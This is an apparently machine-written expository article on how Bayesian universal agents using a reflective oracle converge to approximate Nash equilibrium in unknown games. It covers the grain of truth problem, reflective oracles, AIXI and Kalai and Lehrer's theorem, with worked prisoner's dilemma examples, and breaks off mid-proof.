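# How Universal Agents with a Reflective Oracle Converge to Nash Equilibrium in Unknown Games

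## Agents, games and approximate Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The definition doesn't explain how players would reach an equilibrium. This is a hard question when players start out not knowing how the others will play, because each must learn the others' strategies while those strategies change as the others learn too.

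Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that one kind of learner converges to approximate Nash equilibrium in unknown games. Several agents interact forever in a game, which can be any game that a computer program could simulate. Each agent starts without knowing the rules, the other agents' policies, or even that other agents exist. The agents are called "universal" because each spreads its belief over an enormous class of hypotheses about its environment. They act by Thompson sampling: each agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as would be best if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. For any ε > 0, the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of the best response to the other agents' actual policies tends to 1 over time. When this is true of every agent's policy,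 the agents are in an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The class of hypotheses has to include agents that reason as well as the agent considering them. The three researchers built such a class with a reflective oracle, a randomising device that answers questions about programs, including ones that consult the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) reworked the proofs and extended the construction from two actions to any finite number. These results are about ideal agents. A computer can approximate their policies ever more closely, but nobody can tell in advance how long it must run before the approximation is good.

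### The interaction loop and the value of a policy

The formal setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its terms "agent", "policy" and "reward" correspond to "player", "strategy" and "payoff" in game theory.

Time runs in steps $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$. At each step the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set and then receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, consisting of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history before step $t$ is $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ maps every history to a probability distribution over actions, and $\pi(a \mid h_{<t})$ is the probability of taking action $a$ after history $h_{<t}$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of receiving percept $e$ after that history and action $a_t$. Multiplying these probabilities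 along a history gives the probability that $\pi$ and $\nu$ together produce it.

Both functions may depend on the whole past. Most of reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Leike (2016) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, that this assumption fails here because a learning agent's next move depends on everything it has seen. A learner is therefore not Markov, and in general neither is an environment that contains one. The setting also drops the usual assumption that an agent can recover from its mistakes, and this turns out to matter a great deal.

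Rewards come in for ever, so the agent needs a way to add them up. A discount function gives the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$, with a finite total, and $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k \geq t} \gamma_k$ is the weight that remains from step $t$ on. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ at a history is the discounted reward to expect from there:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\Big|\; h_{<t}\Big]$$

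The factor $1/\Gamma_t$ keeps every value between 0 and 1. An agent that will receive 3/4 at every step has value 3/4, at step ten and at step ten million alike, so a shortfall of ε always means the same fraction of what is still to be had. It does not count what the agent has already lost. The same quantity also satisfies a recursion, which splits it into the next reward and the rest:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{a_t}\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\big(\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1}V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}a_te_t)\big)$$

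The optimal value $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy achieves at the history $h_{<t}$. Because the sets of actions and percepts are finite and the discount weights have a finite sum, a single policy achieves it at every history.

How far ahead does such an agent need to look? The effective horizon

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k \mid \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \leq \varepsilon\}$$

is the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the remaining weight is left. Since rewards never exceed 1, everything beyond the horizon can change a value by at most ε. Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant γ below 1, the ratio $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ is just $\gamma^k$, and the horizon is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$ rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 that makes 459 steps, whatever the agent's age. Other discount functions behave differently. With weights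 $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$ the horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 99 times $t$, so the agent looks further ahead the older it gets. Thompson sampling uses the effective horizon as its unit of commitment: an agent sticks with one hypothesis for that long before it draws another.

### From a game to what each agent faces

A game σ is an environment shared by $n$ agents. At each step, the agents simultaneously choose actions, each using its own policy and history, and the game gives each agent a percept that depends on everything that has happened so far. An agent sees only its own actions and percepts, which may or may not reveal what the others did. The definition includes repeated games and single endless games that never return to the same position, whether the agents' interests coincide or conflict.

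The repeated prisoner's dilemma will serve as an example. Two agents choose at every step whether to cooperate or defect, and each observes the other's choice. Leike uses these rewards, the row agent's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Now take the position of agent $i$. It does not see a game and some opponents; it sees percepts arriving in reply to its actions. Join the game with the actual policies of all the other agents, average over everything that agent $i$ cannot observe, and the outcome is an ordinary single-agent environment, the subjective environment $\sigma_i$:

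$$\sigma_i(e_t^i \mid h_{<t}^i a_t^i) = \frac{\sum \prod_{k=1}^{t}\sigma(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_k^j \mid h_{<k}^j)}{\sum \prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\sigma(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_k^j \mid h_{<k}^j)}$$

The sums run over all the actions and percepts that the other agents could have had, up to step $t$ in the numerator and up to step $t-1$ in the denominator. Agent $i$'s own policy $\pi_i$ does not appear. Wyeth and colleagues check that its factors cancel, because they depend only on agent $i$'s own history, which is the same in every term. The environment is therefore the same whatever policy agent $i$ follows, and every definition from the single-agent setting carries over.

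If the other agent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its opponent's previous action, the subjective environment needs only one bit of memory. When the agent cooperates, it receives a reward of 3/4 if it cooperated last time and 0 if it defected. If the other agent learns, the subjective environment depends on the whole history.

The name "subjective environment" is misleading, because the true game and the true policies determine this environment, and agent $i$'s beliefs about it may be wrong. "Subjective equilibrium", a term from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's work on repeated games, does concern beliefs. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what the agent observes. They can still be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

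Nash equilibrium uses the facts. Agent $i$'s policy is an ε-best response after history $h_{<t}^i$ if

$$V_{\sigma_i}^*(h_{<t}^i) - V_{\sigma_i}^{\pi_i}(h_{<t}^i) < \varepsilon$$

and if at step $t$ this holds for every agent, the agents are in an ε-Nash equilibrium. The optimal value here takes in how the others would react to a deviation, since their policies, reactions included, are part of $\sigma_i$. Two agents that cooperate unconditionally in the prisoner's dilemma each have value 0.75 and could each get 1 by defecting for ever. They are in an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.3 but not for ε = 0.2. If instead both would answer a defection by defecting for ever, then under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9 a deviator collects 1 once and 1/4 ever after, a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, and cooperation is an exact equilibrium. An impatient pair with γ = 0.2 would find the deviation worth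 0.85, so for them the same two policies fall short by 0.1.

### Beliefs, Bayes-optimal agents and AIXI

An agent that does not know its environment can still entertain a list of candidates. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a countable class of environments and let the prior $w(\nu)$ give each of them a positive probability. After a history the agent updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each environment's prior weight by the probability that this environment gave to the percepts that arrived, and rescaling:

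$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\prod_{k<t}\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)}{\prod_{k<t}\xi(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)}, \qquad \xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

Here ξ is the Bayes mixture, the average of all the candidates under their current weights. The mixture is also an environment, so it has an optimal policy. A Bayes-optimal agent follows that policy, which maximises the discounted reward the agent expects under its own mixture.

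The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Its class contains every computable environment, and its prior favours simple ones. An environment whose shortest description takes $K$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-K}$. AIXI is the usual model of a universal agent because its class is so broad, but that breadth also makes it incomputable.

### The grain of truth problem

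Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the agent observes. An agent can therefore count on learning what environment it faces only if its prior gives that environment positive probability. In a game, the environment includes the other agents' policies, and beliefs that meet this condition are said to contain a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayes-optimal agents with a grain of truth come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium when they play a known, infinitely repeated game.

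The catch lies in who the other agents are. If they are Bayes-optimal too, then the class of policies that each agent considers must contain the Bayes-optimal policies of agents who consider that same class. Hutter posed this as an open problem, which Leike words as follows: find a large class of policies that contains the Bayesian agents whose priors give positive weight to everything in the class. Wyeth and colleagues turn it into a formal property of a class of policies paired with a class of games. For every game in the one class and every choice of opponents from the other, each agent's mixture must give positive weight to the true subjective environment, and some Bayes-optimal policy for that mixture must lie in the class of policies. (A weaker version asks of the mixture only that it give positive probability to everything that has positive probability in the true environment.)

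Some solutions are trivial. If each agent's class contains only the equilibrium policies of a known game, everyone's beliefs are true and everyone's policy is optimal, but nobody learns anything. At the other extreme, the class of all policies is too large. It is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to every member.

An example that Kalai and Lehrer discussed, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, lies between the two. Let the policy $\pi_t$ cooperate until step $t$ or until the other agent defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. The class consists of $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ and $\pi_\infty$, which never defects first. For any prior over this class, some policy in the class is a best reply. Once either agent has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to defect as well and get 1/4 instead of 0. Before that, the agent only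 has to choose when to defect first, if ever, and each choice corresponds to a policy in the class.

Under geometric discounting, cooperating once more and then defecting is better than defecting at once exactly when the other agent has a probability above $1/(3\gamma)$ of still cooperating at the next step, which is about 37 per cent for γ = 0.9. Leike and colleagues note that when both agents reason like this, they either cooperate for ever or defect for ever from some step on, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

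If tit-for-tat is added to the class, the class may not contain an agent's best response to its beliefs. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement of the result by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor and Fallenstein worked, describes an agent that thinks the other will very probably always defect but may be playing tit-for-tat. If the odds are 80 to 20 and γ = 0.9, the agent does best to defect at the first step and watch what the other does. If the other defected, the agent goes on defecting. If the other cooperated, it must be playing tit-for-tat, and the agent cooperates from then on, after one step of retaliation. This plan has an expected value of about 0.342. Cooperating at the first step, as tit-for-tat does, gives 0.330, the most that any policy in the enlarged class can achieve, and defecting for ever gives 0.265. No policy in the class follows the best plan,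 because those that open with a defection never cooperate.

(MIRI sums up the plan as "defect until they cooperate, then play tit for tat". Taken literally that would misfire, because two tit-for-tat players who are out of step punish each other in turn for ever. The agent has to let the first retaliation pass.)

Whether the best reply is missing from the class depends on the prior. If tit-for-tat has more than 37 per cent in this two-way belief, opening with cooperation is best and the problem does not arise. But a solution should not depend on a favourable prior, and adding the missing policy to the class does not help in general, because agents who take the new policy into account may have a best reply that is also missing, and so on. AIXI has the same problem with a much larger class. Its class contains the computable environments, but an environment with a second AIXI in it is not computable,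 so two copies of AIXI in one game each give zero probability to the truth. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other. Before 2016, the only classes known to avoid this problem were small ones, on the scale of the prisoner's dilemma example.

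## How a reflective oracle gives agents a shared class of policies

One program can predict another by running it. But if two agents in a game both do this, neither ever acts, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, without end. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, show that unlimited computing power would not help. They use the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the sides match while the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly from source code, no pair of actions is consistent. For example, if the first player shows heads, the second will show tails, but then the first would have predicted that and shown tails too. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any ordinary program will ever stop,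 doesn't solve the problem, because a program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that have one.

Game theory avoids this problem by letting players randomise. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues put the randomness into the oracle that programs query about one another.

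### The two conditions

Let $T$ be a probabilistic Turing machine, which is a program that can flip coins, and let it also send queries to a device $O$, the oracle. Write $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ for the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ when it runs with access to $O$. A query is a triple $(T,x,p)$, where $p$ is a rational number between 0 and 1, and it asks whether that probability is greater than $p$. The oracle replies 1 for yes or 0 for no. It may pick its reply at random, and $O(T,x,p)$ stands for the probability that the reply is 1. Each reply is a fresh draw, even when a program repeats a query. The oracle is reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

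$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad\quad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

For a machine that always halts with output 0 or 1, the second condition applies when the probability of a 1 is below $p$. The oracle must therefore answer correctly whenever $p$ differs from the true probability. If the two are equal, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random with any odds.

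The oracle has more freedom when a machine sometimes runs forever. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and never halts with probability 0.2. The oracle must reply 1 when $p$ is below 0.5 and 0 when $p$ is above 0.7. When $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.7, any reply is allowed, as if the oracle could assign the missing 0.2 to either output.

The conditions also have to hold for machines that query the oracle about themselves, where the reply affects the probability it describes. For example, let $T$ be a machine that asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, outputting 0 if the reply is 1 and 1 if the reply is 0. ($T$ can obtain its own source code by Kleene's recursion theorem.) If the reply is 1 with probability $q$, then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

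If $q$ is greater than 1/2, then $T$ outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, and the second condition requires $q = 0$, a contradiction. If $q$ is less than 1/2, the first condition requires $q = 1$, also a contradiction. The only consistent value is $q = 1/2$, where $T$ outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither condition applies. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip. The same argument works for other thresholds. If $T$ asked about 0.3 instead, the oracle would reply 1 with probability 0.7, and $T$ would output 1 with probability 0.3.

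It is harder to show that one oracle can meet the conditions for all queries at once. For finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose equilibria give the oracle's replies. They consider $n$ queries about machines that always halt and that consult the oracle at most $B$ times per run, only on these same queries. Each query has a player with two actions. The payoff of action 1 is the probability that the query's machine outputs 1, and the payoff of action 0 is $p$. A best response therefore obeys the two conditions, with ties where $p$ equals the probability. Since a machine may consult the oracle several times in one run, each of these players also needs $B$ copies to supply independent draws. For each query, another $B$ players each play a variant of matching pennies against one copy, which keeps the copies' odds equal to the original's. The whole game has $n(2B+1)$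 players, and any Nash equilibrium gives consistent replies to the $n$ queries. The proof for all queries together uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

### One query for one decision

With such an oracle, an agent can choose the better of two actions without simulating anyone. Let $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ be the rewards, between 0 and 1, that follow from actions 0 and 1 in some world, which may contain other agents. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

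$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

The agent asks the oracle whether $E$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and takes the reply as its action. If action 1 has the higher expected reward, the probability is above 1/2 and the oracle must reply 1. If action 0 does, the oracle must reply 0. If the expected rewards are equal, either reply is optimal. The agent halts after this one query, no matter how many similar agents the world contains.

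In matching pennies, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the two players show heads, which is action 1. The first player's machine outputs 1 with probability $s_2$, because showing heads wins with probability $s_2$ and showing tails with probability $1-s_2$. The second player's machine outputs 1 with probability $1-s_1$. If $s_2$ were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads and the second would then always show tails, making $s_2$ zero. If $s_2$ were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make it 1. So $s_2$ is 1/2, and $s_1$ must also be 1/2, since otherwise the second player would strictly prefer one side. Together the two players form a longer version of the contrary machine, and the oracle's coin flips are their mixed strategies. Each player can learn from the oracle that the other shows heads half the time, but not which side the other will show in this round, because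 its own query would get a separate draw.

In other games, more than one set of oracle replies is consistent. If two agents each get 1 for picking the same action and 0 otherwise, there are three consistent pairs of replies, which make both agents always pick 1, both always pick 0, or both flip a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in every one-shot game with finitely many players and two actions each, the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets the two conditions on their queries. They also prove that for each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the agents play, and it can do this only because they all consult the same oracle.

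### Completing programs and listing the class

Solving the grain of truth problem requires a class of environments and policies that an agent can put a prior on, not just a way to make one-shot decisions. The first obstacle is that many programs don't halt. If a program sometimes runs forever, the probabilities of its outputs add up to less than 1, so it defines neither an environment nor a policy. Such programs can't simply be left out, because no algorithm can separate them from the programs that always halt.

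Leike and colleagues complete the programs' output distributions instead of sorting the programs. Given a machine $T$ and an input $x$, they run a binary search for the threshold at which the oracle's replies about $T$ change from 1 to 0. For the machine above, which runs forever with probability 0.2, suppose the oracle's threshold is 0.6. The search tests 1/2 and gets 1, then 3/4 and gets 0, then 5/8 and gets 0, then 9/16 and gets 1, and so on, halving the interval each time. The limit, 0.6, becomes the completed probability of output 1, and output 0 gets the remaining 0.4. $\bar\lambda_T^O$ denotes the completed distribution.

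The search uses the description of $T$ without running it, so it reaches any desired precision in finite time even if $T$ never halts. Completion can only add probability to an output, and it does not change a machine that always halts. To produce an output, a program draws the digits of a random number one by one while it narrows the interval, and stops as soon as these determine which side of the threshold the number lies on, which happens with probability 1.

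The 2016 definition lets the oracle reply at random anywhere in the gap between 0.5 and 0.7. A search can then end at a different point each time, and the completed probability is the average of these points. Wyeth and colleagues instead require one fixed threshold for each possible output, and these must add up to 1. The search then has a unique limit, and the method also works for more than two outputs. They also give the oracle types, so it completes a policy into probabilities over actions and an environment into probabilities over percepts.

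Now list all probabilistic machines that can query the oracle, $T_1, T_2, \dots$, and complete each of them. The result is the reflective class of environments:

$$\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}} = \{\bar\lambda^O_{T_1}, \bar\lambda^O_{T_2}, \dots\}$$

The reflective class of policies, $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$, is constructed in the same way. For any reflective oracle, the environment and policy classes contain every environment and every policy whose probabilities an ordinary program can compute to any desired precision. They also contain some that no ordinary program can compute. The choice of oracle affects which of these they contain, because two reflective oracles may complete the same non-halting program differently.

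If the game is computable and the other agents' policies are in the class, then agent $i$'s subjective environment $\sigma_i$ is also in the class, because a program with the oracle can approximate every factor in the formula for $\sigma_i$, and hence $\sigma_i$ itself. Any prior that gives every member of the class a positive weight therefore gives the true environment a positive weight. It remains to show that agents with such a prior also have policies in the class.

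### The mixture belongs to the class it averages

A Bayes-optimal agent plans with its mixture ξ. If ξ were outside the class, the agent's optimal policy might be too, which is the problem with AIXI. The prior can be any distribution that a program can approximate from below, including one that, like AIXI's, favours simple environments.

The difficulty lies in the updating, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability that the mixture gave to the past percepts. If a program knows this divisor only from below, it knows the quotient only from above, and then it can't sample from the mixture. Leike and colleagues therefore divide by the completed mixture $\bar\xi$, which the binary search can determine to any precision:

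$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}}} w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\bar\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

Here $\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$ is the product of ν's probabilities for the percepts so far, given the actions. The definition of ξ uses the completion $\bar\xi$, but only for a shorter history, so it isn't circular. The machine that samples from ξ uses its own description to query the oracle about itself. This machine exists, so it is on the list, and its completion $\bar\xi$ is in the class.

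What makes $\bar\xi$ useful for learning is that it dominates every member. Leike writes out the steps in his thesis:

$$\begin{aligned}
\bar\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) &= \bar\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\;\bar\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})\\
&\geq \xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\;\bar\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})\\
&= \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\\
&\geq w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \quad\text{for every } \nu\in\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}}
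\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because completion never lowers a probability. In the third line the divisor from the definition of ξ cancels, and the last line drops all but one term of the sum. For example, if the true environment has prior weight $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, then $\bar\xi$ gives the percepts that arrive at least about a millionth of the probability that the true environment gives them, however long the interaction lasts. Because this bound doesn't weaken with time, the mixture's predictions must eventually become good along the history that actually occurs.

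Wyeth and colleagues construct the same kind of mixture over policies, a policy ζ that is itself in $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$ and dominates every policy there. An agent that knows the game can therefore use ζ as its model of each opponent.

### Optimal policies and ties

It remains to find an optimal policy for $\bar\xi$, or for any other environment ν in the class. The value of taking action $a_t$ now and acting optimally afterwards is

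$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k\Big)\prod_{j=t}^{m}\nu(e_j\mid h_{<j}a_j)$$

Computing the optimal value means alternately averaging over percepts and maximising over actions. Since rewards beyond the effective horizon barely affect the value, a program with the oracle can compute it to any precision by looking far enough ahead. This is infeasible in practice. With a discount factor of 0.9, two actions and two possible percepts, a precision of 0.01 requires looking 44 steps ahead, and there are about $3\times10^{26}$ histories of that length.

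Even with such precision, an agent can't always pick the better action by comparing approximate values. If two actions have exactly equal values, then no finite precision reveals this, and an agent that refines its estimates until they differ never acts. Leike and colleagues use the one-shot method here. For actions α and β they construct a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V_\nu^*(h_{<t}\alpha) - V_\nu^*(h_{<t}\beta) + 1}{2}$$

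The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and takes α if the reply is 1 and β if it is 0. It needs one query, whatever the size of the difference.

For the agent that assigned 80% probability to a permanent defector and 20% to tit-for-tat, defecting first was worth about 0.342 and cooperating first about 0.330. With α = defect, the machine outputs 1 with probability about 0.506, so the oracle must return 1 and the agent defects. If the probability of tit-for-tat is exactly 10/27, the two values are equal and the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may then return either answer, or choose at random, because both actions are optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares the best action so far with the next one until it has compared them all.

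This yields a policy in the class that is optimal in ν. It may randomise at ties. Every environment also has a deterministic optimal policy, but Leike and colleagues note that these policies are typically not in the class.

When ν = $\bar\xi$, the Bayes-optimal policy is in $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$, which solves the grain of truth problem. Each Bayesian agent's class includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents with the same class, and its prior gives each of these environments a positive weight. This avoids the circularity that defeated AIXI, because no agent has to be more powerful than the others to predict them. Each agent queries the oracle about the others' programs and gets probabilities back.

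### Agents that know each other's policies

The same tools also solve a simpler case, in which every agent knows the game and the other agents' policies. Each agent's optimal policy then depends on the others' optimal policies, which depend on its own. Leike and colleagues prove that for every game in the class, the class contains mutually optimal policies.

Leike gives the construction in his thesis. One procedure takes programs for the game and for all the agents' policies and returns a program for agent $i$'s subjective environment. A second procedure uses the method of the last section to turn that program into one for an optimal policy. Agent $i$'s program obtains the descriptions of all the agents' programs, including its own, applies the first procedure to them and the second to the result, and runs the policy that comes out. Although the programs refer to one another endlessly, each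 one halts because it only queries the oracle about the others and never runs them. Because the programs always halt, the oracle's answers about them match what they do.

Each agent's policy is an exact best response, so the agents are in a Nash equilibrium with ε = 0. The equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, meaning the policies are best responses after every history, including those that never occur. Nash equilibrium alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, two tit-for-tat players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9 cooperate forever with value 0.75, and neither can gain by changing its policy. But if the second player had defected once, the two would take turns defecting, and the first player's value would be $1/(1+0.9)$, about 0.53, instead of the 0.75 it would get by letting the defection pass. The first player would therefore do better not to carry out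 the threat that supports cooperation. In the reflective construction, no policy can contain such a threat.

In repeated matching pennies, the only mutually optimal policies choose each side with probability 1/2 at every step. In games with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play, and the theorem doesn't specify which. The agents don't learn in this setting. Wyeth and colleagues informally describe the equilibrium as one in which everyone assumes that everyone else is playing a best response to this same set of strategies.

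### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues add an algorithm that converges to one. The algorithm lists all the queries in order. A guess at depth $k$ assigns each of the first $k$ queries a probability of the reply 1, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. To test a guess, the algorithm runs each machine in these queries for at most $k$ steps. Whenever the machine makes one of the first $k$ queries, the algorithm gives each reply with slightly less than its guessed probability, and otherwise abandons the run. It also abandons the run if the machine makes a query further down the list. The resulting output probabilities can be too low but not too high. The guess passes if it satisfies the two conditions with these underestimates, which a program can check in finite time.

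When a guess passes at depth $k$, the algorithm extends it to depth $k+1$, where the grid is twice as fine and the earlier entries may move by at most $2^{-k-1}$. If no extension passes, it backtracks. A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its probabilities gives a guess that passes at every depth, so the search always reaches the next depth eventually. Each depth has only finitely many guesses, so the algorithm backtracks to that depth only finitely often, and its guess there eventually stops changing. The guesses converge to a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues extend the search to any finite number of outputs by adding checks that the thresholds still add up to 1.

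This oracle is limit-computable, so all the policies in the class are too. But a guess that has passed at every depth so far may still fail at the next, so we can never tell from the search that it has settled.

No algorithm can remove this weakness, because no program can compute the oracle's replies to within 1/3 in a known time. If one could, a machine could compute the reply about itself and do the opposite, without flipping any coins. Its output would be certain, so the reply about it would have to be 0 or 1, and a precision of 1/3 is enough to tell these apart. The reply would therefore be wrong. By a similar argument, Leike and colleagues show that no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide whether other programs halt. The direct method would be to ask the oracle about a machine that runs a program and outputs 1 if the program stops. This fails because the oracle must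 reply 1 if the program stops but may also reply 1 if it never stops.

### Why the impossibility results do not apply

Two earlier lines of work seemed to rule out a large class of policies with a grain of truth, and Wyeth and colleagues reply to both. John Nachbar (1997, 2005) studied repeated games such as matching pennies, where neither player has an action that is always at least as good as their other one. He proved that no class of policies can meet four conditions together: the agents learn to predict each other; the class is closed under simple changes such as renaming the actions; it always offers an approximate best response; and it satisfies purity, meaning that for every randomising policy in the class there is also a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability. The reflective class meets the first three conditions but not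 purity. One randomising policy in the class queries the oracle at each step $t$ about whether machine $T_t$ on the list would output 1 with probability above 1/2 after the current history, and then does the opposite. Any deterministic policy in the class is some $T_t$, so at step $t$ it takes an action to which the randomising policy gives probability zero, which purity doesn't allow.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) prove that if each player's rewards are shifted by a small random amount from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the players neither learn to predict each other nor converge to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if the two actions have exactly equal values for it, which has probability zero after such a shift. Since the players don't randomise, either they fail to predict each other or one of them misses a chance to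 exploit the other. This result doesn't rule out convergence in the reflective class, because the class is countable and so almost all of the shifted games lie outside it. Within the class, exact ties can occur. The agents' mixtures include programs that never halt, and Wyeth and colleagues argue that the way the oracle completes these programs can influence the mixtures enough to make the two values exactly equal. They offer this last step as an explanation and don't prove it separately. Foster and Young's theorem still holds for games whose rewards can be any real numbers.

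## Why Bayesian agents reach equilibrium in known repeated games

If every player predicts the others' strategies correctly and plays the best strategy given that prediction, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, as Foster and Young point out in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). The hard question is whether rational players who start out of equilibrium ever learn to predict one another. Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) gives conditions under which they do.

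### Conditions and conclusion

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem has six conditions:

- The agents play the same stage game at every step, forever. A stage game is a single round of simultaneous choices, such as one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and rewards depend only on the current round's actions.
- Each agent knows its own reward for every combination of actions.
- Each agent sees every action that the others take. Game theorists call this perfect monitoring.
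- Each agent has a belief about each opponent's policy, and its beliefs about different opponents are independent.
- These beliefs contain a grain of truth.
- Each agent's policy maximises its expected discounted reward given its beliefs.

An agent doesn't need to know the others' rewards. Wyeth and colleagues point out that it could not use this information anyway, because it doesn't assume the others play optimally.

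An agent that is unsure which policy its opponent follows can express its belief as one policy. Suppose agent $i$ gives probability 0.4 to an opponent that always defects and 0.6 to one that always cooperates. This is equivalent to believing in a single opponent that defects at the first step with probability 0.4 and then repeats its first action forever. We write $\pi_j^i$ for the single policy that expresses agent $i$'s belief about agent $j$.

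Let $P$ be the probability distribution over endless sequences of play that the actual policies produce. Let $P_i$ be the distribution that agent $i$ expects, in which it follows its own policy $\pi_i$ and every opponent $j$ follows $\pi_j^i$. If the beliefs contain a grain of truth, there is a constant $w_i > 0$ such that for every history $h$

$$P_i(h) \geq w_i\,P(h)$$

If agent $i$ gives weights of 0.1 and 0.2 to the true policies of its two opponents, then $w_i$ can be 0.02. The theorem also holds under the slightly weaker condition that every event with positive probability under $P$ has positive probability under $P_i$.

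For every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a time after which the agents play ε-like an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This means that, apart from a set of plays with probability below ε, each event in future play has the same probability under the agents' strategies as under the equilibrium, to within a factor of 1 ± ε. The theorem doesn't determine what the agents would have done in situations that never arise.

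### Predictions merge with the truth

The first half of the proof concerns prediction. Let $R_t = P(h_{<t})/P_i(h_{<t})$ be the probability of the play so far under the true policies, divided by its probability under agent $i$'s beliefs. For any continuation of $k$ more steps,

$$\frac{P(h_{<t+k}\mid h_{<t})}{P_i(h_{<t+k}\mid h_{<t})} = \frac{R_{t+k}}{R_t}$$

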